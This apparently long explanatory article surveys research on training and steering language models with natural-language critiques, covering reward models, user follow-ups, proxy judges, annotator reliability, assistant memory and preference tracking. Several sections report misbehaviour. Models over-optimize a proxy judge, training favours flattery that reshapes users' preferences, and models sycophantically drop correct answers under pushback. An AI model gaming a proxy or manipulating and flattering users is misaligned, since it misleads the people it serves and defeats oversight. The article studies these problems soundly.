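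Few datasets include human critiques, so Wang and colleagues also trained a model to predict the bonus where critiques are missing. They tested the complete method on seven benchmarks that measure how often a reward model picks the answer people preferred. With the smaller of their two models, adding the bonus improved the score on all seven. They report that the average rose from 61.6% to 64.8%, but the seven scores they list for the complete method average 63.4%, which makes the gain about two points rather than three.

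The critiques in this study mix correctness and preference. In one of the paper's examples, the annotator points out historical errors in an answer about the French Revolution. In another, the annotator criticizes a message to a friend who has lost his job for being too cheerful and dismissing his feelings. A reward model that misses the historical errors has probably judged badly, but it might choose the same message as the annotator for a different and equally good reason and still lose the bonus. The benchmark averages don't show whether human critiques helped with both kinds of judgment or mainly with facts.

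### Learning from the user's next message

Users also critique answers unprompted in their follow-up messages. In 2024, researchers built the WildFeedback dataset from real chats in which users expressed dissatisfaction, asked for corrections or otherwise showed what they thought. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues train models directly on such messages, without first turning them into ratings or rewritten answers.

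In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that she said yes or no only. The method shows the model this complaint alongside the original question and measures how the probability of each word in its old answer changes:

signal for a word = log(probability after seeing the complaint / probability before)

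If the complaint lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.8 to 0.2, the signal is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4. Training then makes the comma less likely even when the model hasn't seen the complaint. When the next message is unrelated to the answer, the probabilities hardly change, so the model learns almost nothing.

The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations. One of these, Qwen3-8B, improved from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following explicit instructions, which mostly measures correctness. Its win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on a benchmark where another language model picks the better of two answers, which is closer to measuring preference. When trained on a random sample of conversations instead of the filtered ones, it still improved on both tests, but by less, and it did slightly worse on hard mathematics and coding questions.

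The results for individual preferences look much stronger, but a language model played the user, working from a fixed description of the user's tastes, and also judged the results. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual and simple summaries, a model beat its original version more than 85% of the time. The model adapted again when the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges.

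Real users are harder to learn from. Li and colleagues had a model judge whether the first feedback in each task was relevant, identified a problem, was specific and was actionable. The feedback met all four conditions in 97% of tasks with simulated users but only 50% with real ones. Satisfied users may also leave without comment, so training on follow-ups gives more weight to those who complain. And users can complain only about what the system has shown them, as with unwanted cuisines in the Toronto restaurant study.

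A developer also has to decide which users should get a change that one user asked for. Li and colleagues train two small add-ons to the same model. The first learns from Fixes and changes the default answer. The second learns from Specs, and it reads the request and the default answer, then either leaves the answer alone or suggests a refinement. When they trained the default on both Fixes and Specs, the win rate on the preference-like benchmark fell from 66.4% to 64.6%, and scores on the other two tests fell by about two points. The drops are modest, but they support keeping optional wishes out of the default.

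The second add-on learns when a refinement tends to suit a request, but not who wants it. If two applicants have similar letters and one finds the comments too blunt while the other finds them too soft, the request and the reply may not show which applicant is asking. To tell them apart, a model would need a record of each person, as the Lausanne recommenders had.

### Making a few expert critiques go further

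Expert critiques are expensive, and training a language model can take more than 100,000 judgments. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested how many expert judgments a cheaper judge could replace on two tasks without an answer key. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment research. In both tasks, a stronger language model, a version of Claude Opus, stood in for the human expert.

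The cheaper judge, or proxy, was a copy of the model in training. Training on its scores worked at first, but within a few hundred steps the model began to over-optimize. It kept raising its score from the proxy while the expert's opinion of its work fell. This was hard to reverse, so the researchers tried to stop in time:

1. The model writes new stories, and the expert critiques and scores some of them.
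2. The researchers put this feedback into the proxy's instructions, as a scoring guide or as examples, and keep the versions whose scores agree best with the expert's.
3. They train the model on the proxy's scores for 50 steps.
4. The expert scores about 100 new stories. If its scores haven't clearly dropped, training continues. If they have, the researchers collect fresh feedback and update the proxy.

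This is in-context learning, because the feedback changes the proxy's instructions and not its parameters. In a second version, the researchers fine-tuned the proxy on the expert's feedback. These proxies performed well for longer, so the researchers updated them on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for performance to drop.

Each method is measured against training directly on the expert's scores, which raised the stories' scores by 39 points out of 100. Recovering 35% of that improvement means a gain of about 14 points.

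| | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Experiment plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from training directly on the expert's scores | 39 points | 18 points |
| Recovered with the proxy alone | 8% | 39% |
| Recovered with feedback in the proxy's instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Recovered with a fine-tuned proxy | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

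Fine-tuning clearly worked better than putting feedback in the proxy's instructions. For the experiment plans, feedback in the instructions did no better than no feedback. For the stories it helped, but almost all of the gain came in the early rounds. Even with the savings, a human expert would have a lot of work. The run that recovered 35% on stories used about 3,000 expert samples, which would take 500 hours if a person spent ten minutes reading and critiquing each story.

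The critiques themselves seem to have mattered. A proxy trained on the expert's written feedback, without its scores, recovered about 80%, as much as one trained on both. A proxy trained on scores alone over-optimized within 200 steps in every round, despite having far more data. Some of the advantage may come from reasoning, because the scores-only proxy gave a number directly while the others wrote out their reasoning first.

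The loop resembles a recommender's critiquing cycle, with the model's stories as the reference items. The model soon stops writing the kind of story that the expert critiqued first. If it learns to avoid flat dialogue by filling every scene with witty dialogue, fresh critiques can reveal this new problem, which the old ones won't.

These tasks are closer to preference than to correctness, since nobody can prove one story is better than another. Ye and Benton show that a proxy can learn the taste of one fairly consistent judge, whose scores for the same story typically varied by four or five points. They acknowledge that real experts' preferences are more complicated. A person might tire of a style after 200 stories, or learn to like it.

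### Do annotators have the preferences they report?

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question, asked at different times, were often only weakly related. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. In *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that the same happens when annotators rate a language model's answers. They rank annotators' responses by how much each reveals about a person's values. Non-attitudes reveal nothing, constructed preferences reveal something but may change with the context, and genuine preferences reveal the most. The researchers treat misreadings and other task failures separately, as measurement artifacts.

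Some annotators rated the same or very similar material more than once. In one dataset, an annotator gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another, an annotator scored one version of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harmfulness and another version 0. Among pairs of prompts that meant the same thing, 17% of the annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points.

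The researchers also examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These figures cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show that most ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depends partly on the subject, because the researchers count an inconsistency as a non-attitude if the content gives people no plausible basis for a preference. It is therefore unsurprising that they found non-attitudes mainly in greetings and other routine exchanges.

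Inconsistency among annotators can change what a model learns. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half, so the inconsistency doesn't simply average out.

The new verdicts may not be better. An annotator who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent because her ratings have little room to vary, and such annotators may explain part of the 13-point gap. Removing inconsistent annotators could also remove those who judge each case on its details. The researchers say it is still unclear whether filtering produces better reward models.

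This evidence is about ratings. Researchers could adapt the same four tests to critiques:

| Test | For ratings | For critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Rate the same item again later | Critique the same answer weeks later and see whether the objection is the same |
| Framing | Rate the same content in different words | Change wording that the critique wasn't about and see whether the objection remains |
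| Order | Rate items in a different order | Show a harsher or gentler answer first and see whether "too blunt" becomes "too soft" |
| Related items | Rate other items that involve the same value | See whether someone who objects to one blunt reply objects to others |

Researchers scoring these tests should count omissions and reversals separately. Someone who calls a reply too blunt on Monday and too long on Thursday may hold both opinions and have mentioned whichever came to mind, whereas someone who calls it too blunt and then too soft has reversed her opinion. Researchers should also show critics the refinement and ask whether it is what they meant, since people can repeat the same complaint without knowing what change would satisfy them.

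The nearest test of written reasons is *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), which applies the choice-blindness experiment to annotators. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, the page that asked them to explain their choice showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases. One person who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star was shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

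Annotators' written reasons can therefore justify the answer on the screen rather than the one they originally chose. The experiment probably overstates the problem for ordinary annotation, where both answers usually stay visible and nobody swaps them. Some participants who reported nothing odd still wrote explanations that fit their original choice, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Many of the choices may also have been close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. Still, a developer who rewards a model for matching an annotator's reasons should first check that the annotator would give those reasons again.

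Language models are not an obvious substitute. When Wu told 15 of them that they had preferred the answer they had not chosen, nine nearly always detected the error. But some relied on having their earlier reasoning in context. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when its context included that reasoning and 52% of the time when it included only its choice.

### Judging for someone else

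The recommender studies can't show how reliable annotators' critiques are, because participants in those studies were choosing for themselves. When an annotator calls the reply to the job applicant too blunt, she may mean that she would dislike it, that the applicant would, or that the instructions asked for politeness. A developer who wants to know what applicants value should give more weight to her judgment of what the applicant would dislike than to her reading of the instructions, but the critique doesn't show which she meant.

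Several findings about recommenders depend on this difference. Well-chosen examples probably reminded FlatFinder's users of things they cared about, but examples may do less for an annotator who doesn't know whether the applicant is a nervous graduate or an experienced manager. Recommender users also have a reason to keep critiquing until they find something they want, while an annotator may have no reason to write more critiques than the job requires. Researchers also can't test decision accuracy afterwards, because the annotator hasn't chosen anything that she could keep or exchange.

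Recommenders also usually applied a person's critiques to that person's own search, whereas language model training pools critiques from many people. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer a gentle reply and 40 prefer a blunt one. Under the usual formula for reward models, scoring the gentle reply about 0.4 points higher reproduces that split. But a language model trained to get the highest score will give the gentle reply almost every time, even to people who prefer the blunt one. Written critiques would let the developer see that the annotators want opposite things, but only if the training method keeps that information.

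This matters less for correctness, since a bug affects everyone who uses the program. An annotator may miss bugs, but a developer can measure how often by testing her on programs with known bugs.

### When a system can change what people want

Using the user's own reactions avoids the problem of judging for strangers but creates another. If developers reward a system for a person's later approval, the system can get more reward by changing what she approves of. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) analyzes this incentive by modeling preferences that change over time, partly because of what the system does. It shows that assuming fixed preferences, as standard methods do, can lead developers to reward influence that users may not want.

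Suppose a writer likes candid comments on her drafts. She would give a candid chatbot an approval score of 7 both this month and next month. She would give a flattering one only 6 this month, but 10 next month because she would get used to praise.

| | This month | Next month, by her new preferences | Next month, by her original preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Flattering | 6 | 10 | 6 |

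Over two months, flattery scores 16 on total approval and candor scores 14, so training on total approval favors flattery, even though candor wins by 14 to 12 under her original preferences. Training can therefore produce manipulation that nobody intended.

Always using the original preferences would prevent this but would also block changes that people have good reason to welcome. The renter in Lausanne came to prefer apartments in Morges after learning about a school there, and a program that held her to her first answers would have served her badly. Requiring a choice to satisfy both the old and the new preferences would be safer, but it would also rule out Morges if she had originally disliked it. The 2024 paper compares eight ways of defining a system's goal when preferences change and finds that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious.

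Learning from follow-up messages may not fully create this incentive. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method uses only the message right after an answer, so it doesn't directly reward a model for changing what someone will want a month later. But it also can't detect such a change. When the simulated user's preferences flipped, the model adapted to the new ones, and it would have done the same if its own answers had caused the flip. The researchers warn that users could also deliberately steer a model toward unsafe or manipulative behavior, because the method doesn't distinguish harmless from hostile feedback.

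Critiques of correctness leave less room for this. Flattery can't make a failing software test pass, although a critic who can't check an answer may still be persuaded that it is right. Developers could test for the effect on preferences by randomly assigning people to use a candid or a flattering chatbot for a month, then asking both groups to critique the same new answers. If the people who used the flattering chatbot objected to candor more often, the chatbot would have changed what they ask for. The developers would still have to decide which group's critiques to train on.

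## Critiques as a way to steer a deployed language model

Most people who critique a chatbot's answer just want a better answer. Suppose someone asks an assistant why her laptop won't start. The assistant writes 300 words that begin and end with an apology, and she replies, "Shorter, and stop apologizing." By the rule that Li, Pan and colleagues use to sort feedback, both requests are Specs, since a longer or more apologetic answer could still have solved her problem. "Shorter" is relative to the answer on the screen, while "stop apologizing" sounds like a standing request, but she hasn't said whether either applies to her next question or to a conversation next month.

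### One correction, from the next answer to next month

Applying a critique to the next answer is easy. The model receives the conversation so far as text, including the user's complaint, and writes a shorter explanation without an apology. She can see the effect at once and reverse it by asking for more detail.

Her message stays in the text the model reads for the rest of the conversation. If she later asks for a comparison of five laptops, the model has to work out again whether "shorter" still applies. Her request isn't stored as a separate entry that she could look up or delete. If she takes it back, both messages remain in the text.

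Whether the correction reaches later conversations depends on the product's memory. ChatGPT used to rely on a list of saved memories, but in April 2025 OpenAI let it use past conversations too, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, as it stood in October 2026, lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps as possible sources, and says ChatGPT selects the ones relevant to an answer. Her complaint could therefore affect an answer next month through a saved memory or the old chat itself.

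She can see only part of this, because ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details and the sources shown under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. Withdrawing the complaint can also take more work than making it. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a piece of information less often but doesn't delete its source. To remove a saved memory completely, she has to delete the memory, the chat it came from and any other copies.

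Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes how Claude saves individual topics during a chat, including communication preferences. The user doesn't have to say "remember this", according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. She can read, edit or delete each topic, and every project has a separate memory. In the previous version, deleting a conversation also removed it from Claude's summary of her. Memories now outlast the chats they came from, so if she deletes the laptop conversation, Claude may still keep its answers short.

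| Where the correction acts | Assumed scope | Can she see it? | Can she withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next answer | that answer | yes | yes, by asking again |
| Rest of the conversation | whatever the model infers | her message, but not how the model interprets it | by sending another message or starting a new chat |
| ChatGPT's custom instructions, if she adds it there | her conversations generally | yes, in her own words | yes, by editing them |
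| ChatGPT's memory | any conversation where ChatGPT finds it relevant | partly | yes, but perhaps in several places |
| Claude's memory | one project, or everything outside projects | yes, topic by topic | yes, though the old chat may remain searchable |

Both companies also offer temporary chats that create no memories. These let her keep everything she says within one conversation, but only if she thinks of it before she starts.

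### Do models keep to stated preferences?

A model may not follow a user's preference even when the preference is in its context. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, a test built from 1,000 preferences, each paired with a question whose ordinary answer would be wrong for that user. For example, a user says she doesn't like jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. With ten turns of unrelated conversation between the preference and the question, most of the models tested followed the preference less than 10% of the time.

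They also tried adding a sentence that reminded the model to consider the user's earlier preferences. For questions about restaurants while traveling, the share of answers that respected the preference was:

| | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

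The reminder didn't repeat the preference, so at ten turns Gemini must have been able to find it but hadn't applied it. At 300 turns, the reminder helped only o1-preview.

These models date from 2024, and assistants have improved since. According to OpenAI figures reported by Windows Report, ChatGPT adhered to preferences 55.3% of the time in 2025 and 71.3% in 2026. OpenAI used a different test from PrefEval, so comparing the two sets of results can't measure ChatGPT's progress, but OpenAI's figures imply that it still misses more than a quarter of preferences.

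A user who changes her mind gives the model two conflicting statements. In PrefEval, models followed the later preference more often when it contradicted an earlier one than when it stood alone, perhaps because the extra mention drew attention to preferences in general. But models can also return a value that newer information has replaced. *When Context Changes* (2026) finds that these errors favor the more recent of the replaced values. By that pattern, a user who has asked for long answers, then short ones, then medium ones is more likely to get short answers by mistake than long ones.

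Models have more trouble when users don't say that their preferences have changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates 360 users, each with six months of conversations. One user likes Socratic discussion, but after becoming a chief executive she prefers direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. The model later has to choose the answer that suits her now from five options, one of which usually fits her old preference.

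The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time, and ten did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers kept only questions that five models, some of them among the 25, all got wrong without the conversations. This lowers the scores, so the pattern of errors is more informative than the totals. If the errors had been spread evenly across the four wrong answers, 25% would have fallen on the outdated preference. The average was 29%, and all 25 models were above 25%, which shows a small but consistent bias toward old preferences.

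The researchers also gave two newer models 200 of these questions with only the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra got 27% right and Gemini 4 Argon 58%. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, the scores rose to 49% and 69%. An explicit correction was therefore much more informative than the hints, although GPT-6 Astra still got about half the questions wrong.

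It is unclear whether an assistant should act on such hints without asking. When three people saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority picked the intended new preference for 87% of 60 questions, so the change wasn't always clear even to people. Real life events also don't change most preferences. Li, Paranjape and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and had them rate six related preferences before and after a planned event. After 17.5% of these events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement may be noise, since people's ratings vary even when nothing has happened.

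A model can also apply a preference where it doesn't belong. Suppose the assistant has saved "never apologize", and the user asks it to write to a customer whose order she lost. A letter without an apology would follow her preference but serve her badly. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) describes this kind of over-personalization, in which an assistant has the right preference but uses it "too often, too explicitly, or in the wrong context".

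*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often memories from one part of a user's life intrude on another. It gave 18 models a short list of facts about a user and a question to which some of the facts were irrelevant. For the median model, an irrelevant fact distorted the answer in 53% of cases. The test cases came from a search for combinations that made models fail, so the rate in ordinary conversations is probably much lower. A developer who tests only whether an assistant follows saved preferences would miss these failures, because an assistant that applied every preference everywhere would get a perfect score.

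### From critiques to written rules

A designer can make a correction last by writing it as a rule that the model receives with every request. In *ConstitutionMaker*, Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues (2023) first watched eight professionals at a large technology company write such rules for chatbots. The participants struggled to put their reactions into words and then to turn those words into instructions. For example, they had to turn "I don't like how the chatbot didn't introduce itself" into something like "Introduce yourself at the start of the conversation."

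Their tool, ConstitutionMaker, does the second step for the user. It shows three possible answers at each turn, and the user can praise, critique or rewrite one. For praise and critiques, it offers three ready-made reasons and a box for the user's own. A language model then turns the reaction into a rule and adds it to the chatbot's instructions. One participant complained that a seven-day itinerary for Japan ignored the user's interests. The resulting rule was to ask about interests before providing an itinerary whenever the user mentions a location.

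Fourteen professionals spent 20 minutes with this tool and 20 minutes with a simpler version that showed one answer and left them to write the rules themselves. They wrote an average of 6.8 rules per chatbot with the full tool and 4.4 with the simpler one. They also found turning their feedback into rules easier (5.9 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale) and less mentally demanding (3.0 against 5.2) with the full tool.

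These results show that the tool made writing rules easier, but they don't show that the rules were good. Participants thought the chatbot followed rules written with the full tool better, but no one else checked. The researchers had also encouraged participants to write at least ten rules per chatbot, so they may have written more with the full tool partly because it made that target easier to reach.

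Some of the rules had the wrong scope. One participant praised a vacation chatbot for asking about his budget, and the tool produced the rule "Ask the user their budget before providing vacation options." The chatbot then asked about the budget and nothing else. The participant had liked that it was gathering information, but the rule covered only the example he had praised.

Another participant, using the simpler version, asked for at least ten recommendations and later for exactly one. The chatbot alternated between the two rules. He may not have changed his mind, since he wanted many options while browsing and one when he was ready to decide. Deleting the older rule, as incremental critiquing does, would have removed a preference he probably still had. Adding a condition to each rule would have kept both preferences.

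People do sometimes change the standard itself. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied nine practitioners who used a tool called EvalGen to grade a language model's outputs and set up automatic checks. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to add criteria when they saw a new kind of failure and to reinterpret existing ones to fit what the model produced. The researchers call this criteria drift and conclude that people can't fully settle their criteria before they see outputs.

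FlatFinder's users likewise stated more preferences after seeing well-chosen flats. The study of criteria drift had nine participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how common drift is or how much of it is improvement. Someone who relaxes a criterion after 50 outputs may have realized that it was too strict, or may have grown used to a fault. Larger controlled tests don't seem to exist yet. If drift is common, an assistant that saves a rule from a user's first conversation will often save one that the user would later change.

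### When the critique is wrong

If the user says an answer is too long, the assistant should usually shorten it. But if she says the battery can't be the problem when it is, an assistant that gives in becomes less useful to her, even if she is pleased. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth.

*SycEval* (Fanous et al., 2025) tested three chatbots by disputing their answers to mathematical and medical questions. The chatbots switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.5% of cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7%. A model that never gave in would have avoided the new errors but also missed the corrections, which were about three times as common. Models should therefore distinguish good objections from bad ones, and we can't tell whether they do just by measuring how often they give in.

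Memory adds another source of pressure, because an assistant can defer to a belief the user expressed months ago. In PersistBench, Pulipaka and colleagues also gave models a record of the user's beliefs and asked questions whose answers should not depend on who is asking. The median model failed 97% of the time, again on cases the researchers had selected for difficulty. GPT-5.2 failed least often on these questions, while Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using helpful memories. Performance on the two tasks was only weakly related, so developers have to test for both.

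*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) reports what happens when a memory conflicts with factual evidence. With the memory system Mem0, the assistant was right 70% of the time when the system retrieved only the evidence, 36% when it retrieved both the evidence and the memory, and 6% when it retrieved only the memory. The three groups contained different questions, so the memory may not explain the whole difference. Asking "Are you sure?" didn't help and tended to make the assistant rely even more on misleading or outdated memories. A user who suspects that an old preference has distorted an answer would do better to name the preference than to express general doubt.

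A user who says "Stop apologizing" wants fewer empty courtesies, but a model may also use an apology to admit a mistake. If it interprets her request as a wish for confident answers, it may stop pointing out its own errors. "Don't apologize, but tell me when you've made a mistake" would be a safer rule to save.

### Four design choices from the recommender studies

The recommender studies suggest four ways to help users steer an assistant: show several different answers, offer possible critiques but also let users write their own, let users revoke each preference separately, and ask before generalizing. There is little evidence from language models for any of the four.

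In Chen's trials, people seemed to choose better when they began with seven products instead of one. Seeing three answers at once helped at least one user of ConstitutionMaker. She had told the vacation chatbot that she was traveling with young children, and only one of its answers pointed out that the hikes at Denali were good for children. She turned this into a rule about using information the user has already given. When she later used a simpler version of the tool without the alternatives, she said she missed them. But that version also lacked the suggested reasons and the automatic rules, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of showing three answers. The tool also showed the model's three highest-ranked answers without trying to make them different. And a user can glance over seven cameras much faster than she can read three long answers.

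The evidence on suggested critiques is better. ConstitutionMaker's users mostly picked ready-made reasons when they praised an answer (37 times, versus three they wrote themselves), but mostly wrote their own when they critiqued one (20 times, versus eight ready-made). They may have had more specific things in mind when something was wrong, or the model may have been worse at predicting their complaints than their praise. Either way, a menu without a text box would have kept them from phrasing most of their complaints the way they wanted.

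Suggestions can also supply a reason the user didn't have. One participant disliked an answer about pizzerias but couldn't say why until the suggestions "gave me at least one of many potential reasons". He was glad of the help, but the tool then turned that reason into a general rule, and different suggestions might have led him to a different reason. A designer could reduce this risk by letting users type first and offering suggestions only if they get stuck, though this doesn't seem to have been tested with language models.

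In the Lausanne systems, each preference was a soft constraint that the user could remove without changing the others. If an assistant saves "prefers concise, unapologetic answers" as one entry, a user who later wants longer answers has to rewrite the entry, or delete it and also lose the preference for unapologetic ones.

Forgetting on request is also technically hard. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, gave six memory systems 50 long simulated dialogues containing 135 requests to forget something. A matching version of each dialogue left out the requests, so a system that had never stored the information couldn't get credit for forgetting it. To pass, a system had to forget the information, keep unrelated memories, learn similar facts later and withstand attempts to extract what it had deleted. No system succeeded on more than two of the 135 requests. Simple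 attacks could still extract the information from some systems, while others deleted far more than the user had asked.

The standard is stricter than necessary for a preference for short answers. Being able to extract a deleted home address is a serious problem, but the laptop owner mainly needs the assistant to stop acting on her old request. She would be more affected if the deletion also removed preferences she wanted to keep. The study didn't test whether letting users revoke each preference separately leads to better answers, and there seems to be no direct evidence on that.

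Before generalizing from a critique, an assistant could ask, "Just for this answer, or from now on?" Models rarely ask such questions unprompted. Cook and colleagues got a model to ask more questions by first training it on dialogues with useful questions added after wrong attempts. But those questions were about missing details of a problem, and a model could learn to ask them without learning to ask how far a preference extends.

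*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes a system that records each new preference with a scope (general or limited to one area) and a timescale (lasting or temporary). When a new statement contradicts an old preference, the system can replace the old preference, limit it to certain situations, hold the new one back until there is more evidence, or ask the user. In simulated cases where a user's preference depended on the situation, the system limited the scope 71% of the time, compared with 4% for a system that replaced any preference a new statement contradicted.

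They also prove a condition under which asking is worthwhile:

cost of asking + chance of misreading the reply < chance of error without asking

If the assistant would guess wrong 30% of the time and misread 5% of replies, it should ask as long as the interruption is less than a quarter as bad for the user as a mistake. Hossain and colleagues derived this rule for deciding whether a new preference really comes from the user, but the same reasoning applies to deciding the preference's scope.

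Their system asked a question in about one interaction in 13. The benefit was modest: without questions, the share of genuine changes that the system followed fell by 3.6 points. The experiments could not measure how much the questions would annoy users. The main tests used simulated users, and when the researchers replayed the conversations of 40 real people, they took the answers from stored labels, which were always correct, instead of asking anyone.

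Anthropic already uses a version of this approach for one kind of memory. By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health or religion, and the first time it declines to save one, it offers the user a setting that allows it to save them. If she turns the setting on, she sees a notice each time Claude saves something sensitive. A similar notice when Claude saves "keep answers short" would let her correct the scope of that instruction while she still remembers what she meant. A developer could test whether the notice helps by showing it to a random half of users and comparing how often each half has to repeat or undo a correction over the next month.
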